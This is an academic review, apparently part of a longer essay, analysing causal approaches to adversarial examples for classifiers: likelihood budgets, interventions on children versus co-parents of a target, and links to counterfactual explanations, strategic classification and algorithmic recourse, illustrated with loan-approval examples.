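| +1, +1 | 1.41 | +1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.7, +0.7 | 0.99 | +0.7, 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| +0.5, 0 | 0.50 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 12.6 |
| 0, +0.9 | 0.90 | 0, +0.9 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

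When savings vary a lot among people on the same income, raising income and leaving savings alone lowers the log density by 0.25, which is within a budget of 0.5. When savings follow income closely, the same change lowers the log density by 12.6, so the density falls by a factor of about 300,000. The drop grows without limit as the noise in savings shrinks towards zero. If the model has estimated the variances well, the likelihood budget can therefore allow departures from a tendency while ruling out changes that break a definition. The counterfactual neighbourhood does not adjust for how closely the variables are related.

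Raising income and savings by 1 each lowers the likelihood by only 0.5, but the change has length 1.41, so LCSA can't use it under a norm budget of 1. For continuous features, every record available to LCSA is also available to a norm-bounded attack with the same ε, so the strongest possible LCSA example can't be stronger than the strongest possible norm-bounded one. If LCSA outperforms PGD in an experiment, it has either searched the shared region better or benefited from a scoring rule that discards PGD's invalid examples. With the counterfactual neighbourhood, a causal attack could also outperform PGD by using records outside PGD's norm budget.

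There is a good reason to keep some limit in feature space. In a chain of features where each is twice the one before, a shift of 1 at the start moves the fourth feature by 8. Fatemi and colleagues object on these grounds to methods that measure distance only between noise terms, since the result may be nowhere near the original record. Their own method, which explains a classifier's decisions by finding a nearby record with a different verdict, minimises

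d_X(x, x′) + λ d_U(u, u′)

where d_X is distance between features, d_U is distance between noise terms and λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 only the features matter, as in a norm-bounded attack. As λ grows, the noise takes over, as in the counterfactual neighbourhood. LCSA also uses both kinds of information, but as two separate limits, so an attacker can't trade one against the other.

The likelihood budget behaves differently for records that aren't average. Moving the uⱼ² terms to the other side of the inequality gives

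Σⱼ (uⱼ + Δⱼ)²/σⱼ² ≤ 2γ + Σⱼ uⱼ²/σⱼ²

This region is centred on zero noise, the average record, whatever the original record is. Changes that make a record more typical therefore use none of the budget. For example, an applicant might have an income 0.7 above average and savings 1.4 lower than that income predicts. If income falls by 0.7 and savings rise by 0.7, this applicant becomes exactly average, and the score drops by 1.23. The same change raised an average applicant's score by 1.23, which exceeded the budget.

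So the likelihood condition doesn't test whether an altered record still describes the same person. In the earlier example, an applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 30 would have had savings of 35 on an income of 55. If typical savings equal income, the record (55, 55) has a higher likelihood than (55, 35), even though it requires changing whatever kept this applicant's savings low. In LCSA, only the norm budget keeps the altered record close to the original.

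An altered record can stay within the structural budget γ and still be less plausible than ordinary data, because γ limits only how much the record's score can rise. Zhou and colleagues set γ to a percentile of the scores in the training data, which in their main experiments is the median, so a record that starts with a median score may end up with twice that. With Gaussian noise and 63 continuous features, the number of features in their phishing data, the median score would be about 31. An altered record could then score 62, which fewer than one in 100,000 records drawn from the model would exceed. Using the 10th percentile, the strictest level they tried, would lower γ only to about 25. These figures are a rough guide, since real features are not all continuous or Gaussian.

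### Forced values and unlikely values

Suppose an attacker uses a hard intervention to set savings 0.9 above the value that income predicts, then updates everything that depends on savings. The record fully meets the propagation standard, because the attacker altered one feature on purpose and every other feature has the value that the model gives it. But if the noise in savings has a standard deviation of 0.1, the forced value is nine standard deviations from the prediction, and the likelihood score rises by 40.5. Now suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker raises income by 0.5 without updating savings. The record fails the propagation standard, but the score rises by only 0.25.

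Each record passes one standard and fails the other. The conflict comes from a general dilemma about counterfactuals, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) trace through philosophy and psychology in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. In an SCM, the equations and the noise together determine every value, so a value could have been different only if an equation had failed or the noise had been different. Interventional counterfactuals, which Pearl's three steps produce, replace an equation and keep the noise, while backtracking counterfactuals keep all the equations and change the noise.

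They work through one model in both ways:

X = U_X
Y = X + U_Y
Z = X + Y + U_Z

The noise terms are independent and standard normal. The observed record is (1, 2, 2), so the noise is (1, 1, −1). The intervention do(Y = 3) leaves X at 1 and raises Z to 3, so the counterfactual record is (1, 3, 3). Backtracking gives no single counterfactual record, because several changes to the noise would produce Y = 3. If only U_Y changes, to 2, the record is (1, 3, 3), the same as under the intervention. If only U_X changes, to 2, the record is (2, 3, 4). If U_X and U_Y both rise to 1.5, it is (1.5, 3, 3.5).

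Applying a likelihood budget to these records shows how it differs from an intervention. The score rises by 1.5 for (1, 3, 3), by 1.5 for (2, 3, 4) and by 1.25 for (1.5, 3, 3.5). With γ = 1.3, an attacker who wanted Y = 3 could use the last record but not the first, even though the first is the exact interventional counterfactual. Because the score squares each noise term, it rises less when a change is spread over several moderately unusual causes than when it is concentrated in one. An attacker can therefore lower the score by also changing X, a cause of Y that an intervention on Y would never alter.

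Fatemi and colleagues prove that one backtracking answer always matches the intervention when the equations are invertible in their noise. In that answer, every other variable keeps its noise, and the intervened variable gets the noise that would have produced its forced value. Hard interventions and changes to the noise can therefore produce the same records. The definitions differ on whether the noise needed to explain the forced value should count against the attacker.

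CADE, the attack by Cai and colleagues, sets the noise of the intervened variable to zero, inserts the forced value directly, and uses the recovered noise only for the other features. LCSA counts the intervened variable's noise in full.

The gap at the feature an attacker forces also counts in the measure that Zhou and colleagues use to judge attacks on synthetic data. Their structural consistency error is the squared gap between each feature and the value that the true equations predict from its causes, averaged over the features. One of their datasets is a chain with x₂ = 2x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 0.5x₁, each with noise of variance 0.01, and a fourth feature that depends on x₃. Take a record with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 2.5. An attacker who forces x₂ to 2.5 and correctly raises x₃ to 3 still has a gap of 0.5 at x₂, so the error is 0.25/4, or about 0.06. An attacker who forces x₂ to 2.5 and leaves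 x₃ alone has two such gaps and an error of about 0.13, so perfect propagation only halves the error. Changing x₁ instead and updating the rest would leave no gap in the later features.

The measure has a related problem with noisy data, because it compares each feature with its noiseless prediction, whereas a counterfactual keeps the original noise. The applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 30 has a gap of 20 before anyone alters the record, and the correct counterfactual, (55, 35), has the same gap. The noise in Zhou and colleagues' synthetic data is tiny, so this problem hardly matters there. The penalty for forced values still matters, and it would put an attack like CADE, which they didn't test, at a disadvantage.

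The appropriate definition depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who moves money into a savings account has intervened on savings. Their balance may be very unusual for their income, but the record is genuine, so a low likelihood is no reason to call it impossible. Someone who enters false figures on an application form hasn't intervened on anything the causal model describes, so no other feature will change unless they change it themselves. A likelihood budget suits this case better because the whole record has to look ordinary. If the lender also screens for unusual records, likelihood matters for the genuine saver too.

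Cai and colleagues go further and treat a low likelihood under the original model as an advantage. A classifier learns the relations in its training data, including the relation between the target and its effects, and continues to rely on a relation after an intervention replaces it. Cai and colleagues therefore search for adversarial examples in the shifted distribution that the intervention creates. A tight likelihood budget would prevent LCSA from searching there.

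## The theory of where to intervene

Cai and colleagues argue that an attacker can choose which features to change from a causal graph alone. The attacker should change the target's children. Changing a co-parent should have no effect by itself, provided the attacker also updates the features that depend on it. They begin with a linear model small enough to work through by hand, then extend the argument to neural networks.

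### A linear model with one weak point

The model has a target y and three features:

x₁ = u₁
y = a·x₁ + u_y
x₂ = b·x₃ + c·y + u₂
x₃ = u₃

So x₁ is a parent of y, x₂ is a child and x₃ is a co-parent. The noise terms are independent and normal with mean zero. If someone predicts y from all three features by least squares, the weights are

w₁ = aσ₂²/D, w₂ = cσ_y²/D, w₃ = −bcσ_y²/D, where D = σ₂² + c²σ_y²

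Here σ_y² and σ₂² are the variances of u_y and u₂. When a, b, c and all the variances are 1, the weights are ½, ½ and −½. The parent x₁ is an estimate of y with error u_y, and the difference x₂ − x₃ is another estimate with error u₂. The two estimates are equally reliable, so the regression averages them. The co-parent x₃ gets a negative weight only because subtracting it removes its effect from x₂.

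For example, the record (1, 2, 1) has y = 1, and its u_y and u₂ happen to be zero. None of the changes below affects y, so the right answer is always 1.

| Change | New record | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 1) | 1 |
| do(x₂ = 4) | (1, 4, 1) | 2 |
| do(x₃ = 3), then update x₂ | (1, 4, 3) | 1 |
| Set x₃ to 3 and leave x₂ alone | (1, 2, 3) | 0 |

Intervening on the child by η moves the prediction by w₂η. Intervening on the co-parent moves x₃ by η and x₂ by bη, so the prediction moves by (w₂b + w₃)η, which is zero.

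The attack in the last row succeeds entirely through the child, although it appears to target the co-parent. With x₃ at 3, the equations put x₂ at 4. Holding x₂ at 2 requires a second intervention that lowers it by 2, and this lowers the prediction by 1. An attacker who skips propagation therefore implicitly intervenes on the child.

With a budget of 1 for each feature, the strongest upward norm-bounded attack raises x₁ and x₂ by 1 and lowers x₃ by 1, which gives (2, 3, 0) and a prediction of 2.5. A child intervention of the same size reaches only 1.5. With x₃ at 0 and y still at 1, x₂ should be 1, so the attack has pushed it up by 2. This accounts for 1 of the 1.5 units gained, and the other 0.5 comes from raising the parent while assuming that y stays the same. The norm-bounded attack raises the prediction three times as much as the child intervention here because it includes changes that,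 under the causal model, are not allowed or would change y itself.

The regression's vulnerability depends on the noise. If the parent almost determines y, then σ_y is close to zero, the weights approach (a, 0, 0), and there is hardly anything to attack. If x₂ has very little noise of its own, the weights approach (0, 1/c, −b/c), and the prediction depends almost entirely on a feature that an attacker can change without affecting y.

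### Why the child and not the co-parent

For classifiers in general, Cai and colleagues work with p(y | x), the probability of each target value given the features. A network with enough capacity and data should closely approximate this distribution.

Proposition 1 is the standard result that this probability depends only on the Markov blanket of y. The proof uses the same kind of product as LCSA's likelihood score, with one factor for each variable, including y, given its parents. Dividing this product by its sum over all values of y gives p(y | x). Factors that don't contain y cancel, which leaves the factor for y and the factors for its children. Besides y, these contain only its parents, children and co-parents.

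Proposition 2 follows from asking which factor an intervention replaces.

Suppose the attacker sets a child xⱼ of y from outside. Its value no longer depends on y, so its factor also cancels from p(y | x), and a correct predictor would stop treating xⱼ as evidence about y. Dividing the old p(y | x) by the new one shows that they can agree everywhere only if the old factor for xⱼ had the same value for every y. But then y would have no influence on xⱼ, which contradicts xⱼ being a child of y.

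If the attacker sets a co-parent that isn't also a child, p(y | x) stays the same. This intervention replaces only the co-parent's own factor, which doesn't contain y and had already cancelled.

In the earlier lender example, the target is financial distress, the child is a missed payment and the co-parent is a failure in the bank's payment system. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 borrowers are in distress. In a normal month, 60 of them miss a payment, and so do 45 of the other 900. A borrower who misses a payment therefore has a 57% chance of being in distress (60 out of 105), and one who pays on time has a 4.5% chance (40 out of 895). During a system failure everybody misses a payment, so a borrower who misses one has only the base-rate 10% chance of being in distress.

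If a benefactor makes everyone's payment in a normal month, the classifier gives each borrower a 4.5% chance of distress, but the true share is 10%. The classifier is wrong because the benefactor intervened on the child, the payment. If a saboteur takes down the payment system instead, the classifier's inputs are a missed payment and a system failure, and it correctly gives each borrower a 10% chance.

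In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) had already proved a more general result about which features a regression can safely use if it has to work in environments that nobody has observed yet. They discard every child that an intervention acts on directly, together with everything downstream of it, and then keep the smallest set of remaining features that makes the others redundant, which they call the stable blanket. If no intervention acts directly on a child, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket, which gives the co-parent half of Proposition 2. The same holds for interventions on parents, or on effects of the children that are not children themselves, so co-parents are not the only features that can be intervened on without changing p(y | x). Cai and colleagues rule out parents for a separate reason, that changing them can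 change the right answer.

### What Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee

The part of the proposition about children shows only that the old and new probabilities differ somewhere, not that they differ for the attacker's record or by enough to change its class. It also doesn't hold when the parents determine y exactly, because a correct predictor then never needs the child, and no intervention on the child changes p(y | x). The proof as written covers only hard interventions, although the proposition allows any new mechanism for the child.

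The co-parent half has a bigger gap, because a probability that is correct for a group can still lead to the wrong classification of one of its members. For example, a borrower in distress misses a payment in a normal month. The classifier gives a 57% chance of distress and, with a threshold of 50%, correctly flags the loan. If the attacker makes the payment system fail, the payment is still missing, so the fully propagated record differs only in the failure. The classifier now gives a 10% chance and doesn't flag the loan, although the borrower is still in distress. This error occurs even though the classifier is the best one possible and the attacker changed only a co-parent and respected every mechanism.

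This can't happen in the linear model because subtracting x₃ removes its effect exactly. But a system failure destroys the information that the missed payment carried. The advice to ignore co-parents is therefore safe only where a predictor can undo their effect on the child, as with additive equations. Elsewhere, an attacker may well want to intervene on a co-parent that masks the evidence.

This analysis assumes an ideal predictor, which real training doesn't produce. For example, a common precaution against overfitting is to add a mild penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of their squares, the linear model's weights become about 0.47, 0.48 and −0.43, and the effects of the co-parent no longer cancel. Raising x₃ by 2 moves the prediction by only 0.09, but raising it by 10 moves it by 0.43, almost as much as raising the child by 1. A neural network's output could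 be anything when x₃ is near 10, because it was trained on no data in that range. Cai and colleagues similarly explain the partial success of co-parent attacks in their image experiments by saying that gradients find weaknesses peculiar to the trained network and that imperfectly generated images cause it to make errors.

### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

An attacker also needs to know which features are children of y, and data alone may not show this. In the linear model with normal noise, y = x₁ + u_y fits exactly the same data as an equation in the other direction, x₁ = ½y + noise, and the regression weights are the same. But x₁ is a valid target only if the second equation is true, which makes it a child of y. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) lists several causal discovery methods that can determine the direction under extra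 assumptions, such as nonlinear equations or noise that isn't normal.

Their own method uses data from several environments, for example before and after some gene knockouts. If the features include all the direct causes of y, called its parents, the distribution of y given its parents stays the same under any intervention that doesn't act directly on y. The method therefore looks for every set of features whose relation to y stays the same across the environments, then keeps only the features that all of these sets share. With a chosen probability such as 95%, all the features it keeps are parents. This would give an attacker a list of features to avoid. However, the list may be short or empty. The method leaves out any parent that the environments don't reveal, so a feature missing from the list is not necessarily a child.

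Hidden common causes do more damage. Suppose the lender's data don't record system failures but do record outage reports, which the bank's engineers file whenever the system fails. A report has no effect on payments and is neither a child of distress nor a co-parent. But a classifier will use it in place of the missing feature, giving a borrower who missed a payment a 10% probability of distress if there is a report and 57% if there isn't. If someone files a false report in a normal month, the classifier gives 10% to borrowers who missed a payment, although 57% of them are in distress. The false report really changes p(y | x), even though reports would be a useless feature under Proposition 2.

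*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) works out the general conditions. Intervening on a feature can disturb the prediction if that feature shares a hidden cause with a child of y, or is linked to that child through a chain of hidden causes. Without hidden causes, the parents of y always give a stable prediction as long as nobody intervenes on y itself. That guarantee can fail if y shares a hidden cause with the intervened feature, and there may then be no stable set. In other cases there may be several. Variables in a causal loop have to be treated as a group.

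Hidden causes give the attacker more options than Cai and colleagues list, and make those options harder to find from the graph of observed features. On defence, *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) likewise notes that a model built on the Markov blanket is safe only if nobody intervenes on the target's symptoms and the data include all of their causes.

### Variables behind an image

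Pixels make poor causal variables, so for images Cai and colleagues apply the argument to latent variables, the unobserved properties of the scene that determine the picture. One of their datasets has drawings of a pendulum lit from above. Its latent variables are the pendulum's angle (the target y), the light's angle, and the shadow's length and position. Together they make up a vector z, and the image x is a function of z and some noise.

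The image is now a common effect of y and every other latent variable in z, so those variables are all co-parents of y. Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee that they are harmless, because it assumes that the classifier receives the co-parents as input.

Hiding x₃ in the linear model shows the difference. A regression on x₁ and x₂ alone has weights ⅔ and ⅓. For the record with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, it predicts 1.33. After do(x₃ = 3), x₂ rises to 4 and the prediction rises to 2. The same intervention did not change the prediction when the regression included x₃ as an input and subtracted it.

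Proposition 3 covers this case. To compute p(y | x) from an image, one considers every combination of latent variables z that could have produced it and weights each by its probability p(z). The way z produces an image stays fixed, so an intervention can change p(y | x) only if it changes p(z).

This condition is only necessary, and an attacker needs a sufficient one. To provide it, Cai and colleagues argue that changing p(z) also changes p(y | x) unless the different distributions happen to give the same totals or their differences happen to cancel, and that such a coincidence has probability zero when the parameters are chosen randomly.

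The argument overlooks a systematic exception. If an image reveals every latent variable exactly, only one z could have produced it, so p(z) drops out of the calculation. An ideal classifier would then infer the pendulum's angle correctly from the image, even if someone had changed the shadow. Changing the latent variables can mislead an ideal classifier only when the image leaves some doubt about y. Cai and colleagues deliberately introduce such doubt into the pendulum dataset by adding random errors to the pendulum's angle in 15% of the data when drawing the images, to represent measurement error. This gives a classifier a reason to use the shadow as well.

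When a photograph clearly shows a car, there is little doubt about the label, so p(z) matters little. Cai and colleagues' motivating example is a car in space, which they say a network mistakes for a satellite because of the background. But if the car is plainly visible, an ideal classifier would still recognise it, provided the training data gave such scenes any probability. If they didn't, p(y | x) is undefined there, and the mistake comes from how the network extrapolates. Proposition 3 doesn't cover extrapolation, which may be the more important weakness for photographs.

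### What it costs to use only the parents

Cai and colleagues call (a, 0, 0) the most robust set of weights for their linear model, because intervening on x₂ or x₃ cannot change a prediction that depends on neither. The theory in Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) supports this. The paper traces the stability of causal predictors to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and connects it to worst-case error. Among linear predictors, the one with the true causal weights has the smallest worst-case error over all perturbations, however strong, that leave y's own equation unchanged.

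But dropping the child improves accuracy only when the attack is strong enough. On ordinary data, the regression on all three features has a mean squared error of 0.5, while the parent-only regression has an error of 1. If an attacker adds η to x₂ in every record, the full regression's error rises to 0.5 + η²/4, so the full regression remains more accurate until η reaches about 1.4. An attacker who chooses the sign of each record's shift to increase the error needs an η of only about 0.7 to erase that advantage.

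Whether parents alone are the best choice also depends on which features the attacker can change. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the causal predictor is the unique worst-case optimum when interventions can affect all the features with arbitrary strength. If the attacker can change only some of them, the stable blanket does better. For example, the linear model could have a second child, x₄ = y + u₄, with noise of variance 1, that no attacker can change. Using all the features then gives an error of 0.33, and dropping x₂ and x₃ raises it to 0.5. Dropping x₄ as well doubles the error to 1 without adding protection.

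Tests show the same trade-off. In the simulations in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023), models that used all the features had lower errors than parents-only models while the environment stayed the same, because a child of y helped to predict it. When the environment changed, only the models with all the features got much worse. The errors of parents-only models also changed less between environments on three lung cancer datasets. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found that non-causal models sometimes failed catastrophically under intervention. Some still had a slight advantage on average, because a causal model has no inputs for predicting a variable without parents.

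*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical about how much this helps in practice. It notes that ordinary training frequently beats methods that require stable features in realistic benchmarks, partly because the stable features may predict weakly and the available data often can't identify them. Its own results are about choosing between candidate predictors with a small labelled sample from the new environment. The sample needed grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the candidates' errors, and no method can reliably do better. In the linear model, the gap is 0.06 when η is 1.5 and 1.75 when η is 3, so detecting the smaller shift would take about 28 times as many labelled records. A defender may therefore notice a crude attack on a child variable quickly, but a moderate one only after it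 has done a lot of harm.

A model can also reduce the child's weight without dropping the child entirely. Pfister and colleagues consider a model with a parent and a child but no co-parent, where the training data already contain interventions on the child. If these have variance V, least squares gives the parent a weight of (1 + V)/(2 + V) and the child 1/(2 + V). With no interventions, both get ½. With V = 8, the parent gets 0.9 and the child 0.1, even though the regression uses no information about which is which. The child's weight approaches zero as V grows but never reaches it. A bank that has trained its model on years of manipulated applications should therefore be harder to fool than Proposition 2 suggests, at least by the kinds of manipulation already in its data.

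### Other explanations of vulnerability

The idea that classifiers are vulnerable because they lack causal understanding is older than CADE. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) defines a valid attack as an intervention on variables that someone can manipulate, excluding the target and its causes. For tabular data, this already limits the attacker to the target's children and co-parents. The paper also reports that training a digit classifier on images shifted in one direction made it worse at handling shifts in the other direction, which suggests that it had learned to handle one manipulation without learning what defines a digit.

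They disagree with Cai and colleagues about co-parents. Their defence learns how y and the co-parents produce the child, then applies Bayes' rule to recover y. They argue that if it learns this relation perfectly, it is "perfectly robust" to changes in co-parents, whereas an ordinary network does not use the stable mechanism. But Bayes' rule gives the same p(y | x) that an ideal ordinary network would learn, so in theory neither has an advantage, and any difference has to come from limited data. A model with the right causal structure may extrapolate better to rare values of a co-parent, which is where the earlier regression with imperfect weights went wrong. Neither model could help the borrower whose missed payment coincides with a system failure.

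In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) apply causal reasoning to norm-bounded attacks on images. In their graph, content and style are independent causes of the image, and only content determines the label. Once the image is known, content and style become informative about each other, just as distress and a system failure do once the lender sees a missed payment. A network can therefore use style as evidence for the label, and they conclude that relying too much on this correlation between style and label is the origin of adversarial vulnerability.

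That conclusion seems too strong. Their perturbation is a separate variable that depends on the image, the label and the network's own parameters, and they accept that a small perturbation hardly changes the style. The attack alters the association between label and style, but almost any perturbation that fools a network and preserves the label could be described that way. The defence they derive also closely resembles existing forms of adversarial training, so its success is only weak evidence for the causal explanation over others.

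Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to a different structure, in which a hidden factor influences both the image and the label. They built a toy dataset in which shapes determine the class and coloured blocks only correlate with it. PGD attacks on an ordinary network mostly altered the blocks, but after training designed to suppress such correlations, the attacks had to alter the shapes. The experiment is decent evidence that attacks will exploit a spurious cue when there is one. However, because the researchers added the cue themselves, the experiment can't show how much of the vulnerability in ordinary photographs comes from spurious cues.

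Some adversarial vulnerability can be explained without causal structure. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The representations then overlap, so a perturbation aimed at one concept also disturbs others. In synthetic tests where they controlled the overlap, overlap alone was enough to create adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier argument that many tiny changes add up doesn't depend on causal structure either.

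*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) supports an earlier finding that training against norm-bounded attacks can make networks less robust to changes in spurious correlations. If reliance on those correlations explained most of the attacks, the training should make networks more robust to such changes. The two weaknesses are therefore at least partly separate, so a network can resist PGD and still be easy to fool by intervening on a child variable in the causal graph.

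## Telling a fooled classifier from a real change in the outcome

A real pay rise can justify approving a loan because it can make the applicant more likely to repay. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an applicant who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score. This also changes the features and flips the decision, but the approval is an error because the applicant is no more likely to repay.

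### Recomputing the label

To check that a classifier has mislabelled an altered input, we need that input's true label. This label is hard to get for a newly made input, so norm-bounded attacks reuse the original input's label and assume that no change within the norm bound ε affects it (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*).

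The assumption can fail even for images. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and classifiers trained to ignore small changes still labeled it a 3. One model had been proven to classify 87% of test digits correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4. On digits altered within that limit to change how people read them, the model's labels matched people's 60% of the time when a program had made the changes, and 12% when the researchers had made them by hand.

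A better distance measure is unlikely to solve this. It would have to put every input closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could give a new input the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

If the causal model includes the target, Pearl's three steps can recompute the label along with the features, which allows a different test. If no causal path leads from the altered features to the target, the graph alone shows that the label stays the same. Otherwise, recomputing the label also requires the target's equation and noise.

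In the linear model from the theory of where to intervene, y = x₁ + u_y and x₂ = x₃ + y + u₂, and the regression predicts ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₃. The original record is (1, 2, 1), with y = 1 and no noise in y or x₂.

| Change | New record | Prediction | True y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the parent x₁ by 1 and update the rest | (2, 3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Raise the child x₂ by 1 | (1, 3, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
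| Strongest upward norm-bounded attack if y stays at 1 | (2, 3, 0) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Strongest upward norm-bounded attack if y is recomputed | (0, 3, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The attack in the third row looked three times as strong as the child intervention when y was held at 1, but the two have the same error once y is recomputed. The attack in the last row instead lowers x₁, like an applicant who has lost income and props up the rest of the record. Holding the label fixed can therefore exaggerate an attack's success and lead the attacker in the wrong direction.

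Cai and colleagues' rule against changing parents is therefore safe, but stricter than necessary. An attacker only needs the new prediction to differ from the new outcome, and changing a parent can achieve that. With a yes-or-no label, for example, a small pay rise might lead the classifier to approve a borrower who would still default.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a decision, for example that a bank would have approved their loan if they had earned €5,000 more and had one loan fewer. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, starts from the observation that researchers can find both kinds of object by solving one problem:

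minimise d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_des) over x′

Here d measures how far the new input x′ is from the original, d′ measures how far the classifier's output f(x′) is from the desired output y_des, and λ sets the relative weight of the two distances. Some researchers had concluded that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are the same thing.

Freiesleben's counterexample is a perfect classifier. Given an image of a 3, one can still find the closest input that the classifier labels differently, such as a 9 that looks much like the 3. That label is correct, so a perfect classifier has counterfactual explanations but no adversarial examples. The essential difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. A smaller difference is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different label, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

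In the paper's example of an attack, an applicant reports two more pets than they have, because the bank's model has learned that pet owners tend to repay. Freiesleben suggests seeing adversarial examples in causal terms, as "small modifications in causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction". His other description of them, as changes that violate the causal structure, is too narrow. A dummy credit card account is a real account with its usual effect on the credit score, so it violates no equation, but it can still fool the lender.

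The first description must also require, as Freiesleben does, that the classifier was right to begin with. Suppose the bank wrongly rejected a reliable borrower, who then invents two pets and gets the loan. The lie has corrected an error, so the new input isn't an adversarial example by his definition.

Freiesleben offers the causal reading as a direction for research. Causal models are very hard to obtain, and pixels may be the wrong variables for one. A model of the objects in the picture might work better. He thinks partial causal knowledge could often be enough. That seems right for the pets example, where one needs to know that pets don't affect repayment but doesn't need to know what does.

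### Gaming and improvement

Research on strategic classification studies how people change their features in response to a decision rule. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call a response gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome, and improvement if it also changes the outcome for the better. In their example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants start contributing more. This is improvement if contributing builds skill and gaming if it is only a sign of skill, but the company's records could look the same in both cases.

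Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also work out the direction of cause and effect. Suppose we know which variables are directly linked but not which causes which. To test the link between contributions and skill, we treat skill as the outcome, make contributions easy to change and everything else practically impossible to change, and ask the designer for a rule that raises skill. The designer will find one if contributions cause skill, and will report failure if skill causes contributions, because then no rule can work. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of all of them.

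The proof assumes that a cause can always be changed in some way that raises its effect on average, which holds for a broad class of models with additive noise. Observational data generally can't establish which way causation runs, so a designer also needs assumptions or experiments to work out how to encourage improvement. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses experiments, in which a decision-maker learns which features matter by observing how people respond. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that all methods in this area have to assume something about the causal structure.

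Knowing which features are causes isn't enough, because the effort people need to change each feature also matters. Miller and colleagues consider a model in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, such as study, skill and a test score, and the rule rewards only Z. If studying makes the score easier to raise, people may both study and raise the score directly. Under one cost function that fits their formula, people raise study by 0.5, which raises skill by 0.5, and they raise the score by 1. Miller and colleagues would call this improvement, because average skill has gone up. But the score has gone up twice as much, so the rule now overrates everyone who responded. A test for adversarial examples has to compare the prediction with the outcome for each person, because an average improvement can hide these errors.

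They also note that the word "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. The causal definition covers only whether the outcome changed, not whether the applicant did anything wrong.

### The same calculation used as advice

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) compute recourse, or advice on reversing a decision, much as a causal attacker would compute an attack. They look for the intervention that requires the least effort to change the decision, taking into account its effects on other features.

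In their example, a lender approves a loan once salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. A standard counterfactual explanation would suggest increasing the balance to $30,000. But people in this model save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the total becomes $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. By their measure, getting the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

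The calculation does not include repayment. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as one way to increase a bank balance. Borrowing $5,000 from relatives would also bring the total to $225,000, but it would leave the applicant with another debt.

Minimum-cost recourse, which recommends the least demanding change that would get the applicant approved, is also fragile. If the applicant's starting salary is a dollar lower, the same raise leaves them just short of approval. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is always someone arbitrarily similar to the applicant who could take the same action and still be rejected.

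*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) adds the requirement that advice should improve the outcome itself. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, develop this into a method for finding the least demanding action with a high enough chance of a good outcome. In their example, a hospital admits visitors if a model predicts they are unlikely to have Covid. Cough drops might get an infected visitor admitted, while vaccination lowers the actual risk of infection. The visitor's infection status is unknown, so the method computes the result for both possibilities and weights the results by the probability of each.

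In a simulation of hiring programmers, ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only that applicants polish their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and almost nobody became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or more experience, which took more effort. In another simulation, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse improved the outcome about half the time, because its recommendations only had to reach the classifier's 50% threshold. The methods used the correct causal model in all these tests, so the results don't show how well they would work with a wrong one.

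In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) show that changing a real cause can still fool a classifier. In their example, whether an applicant is qualified depends on having a degree and on autonomy, an unmeasured trait spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it exceeds 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. The classifier accepts graduates because 55% of them are qualified, and it rejects only inactive applicants without a degree.

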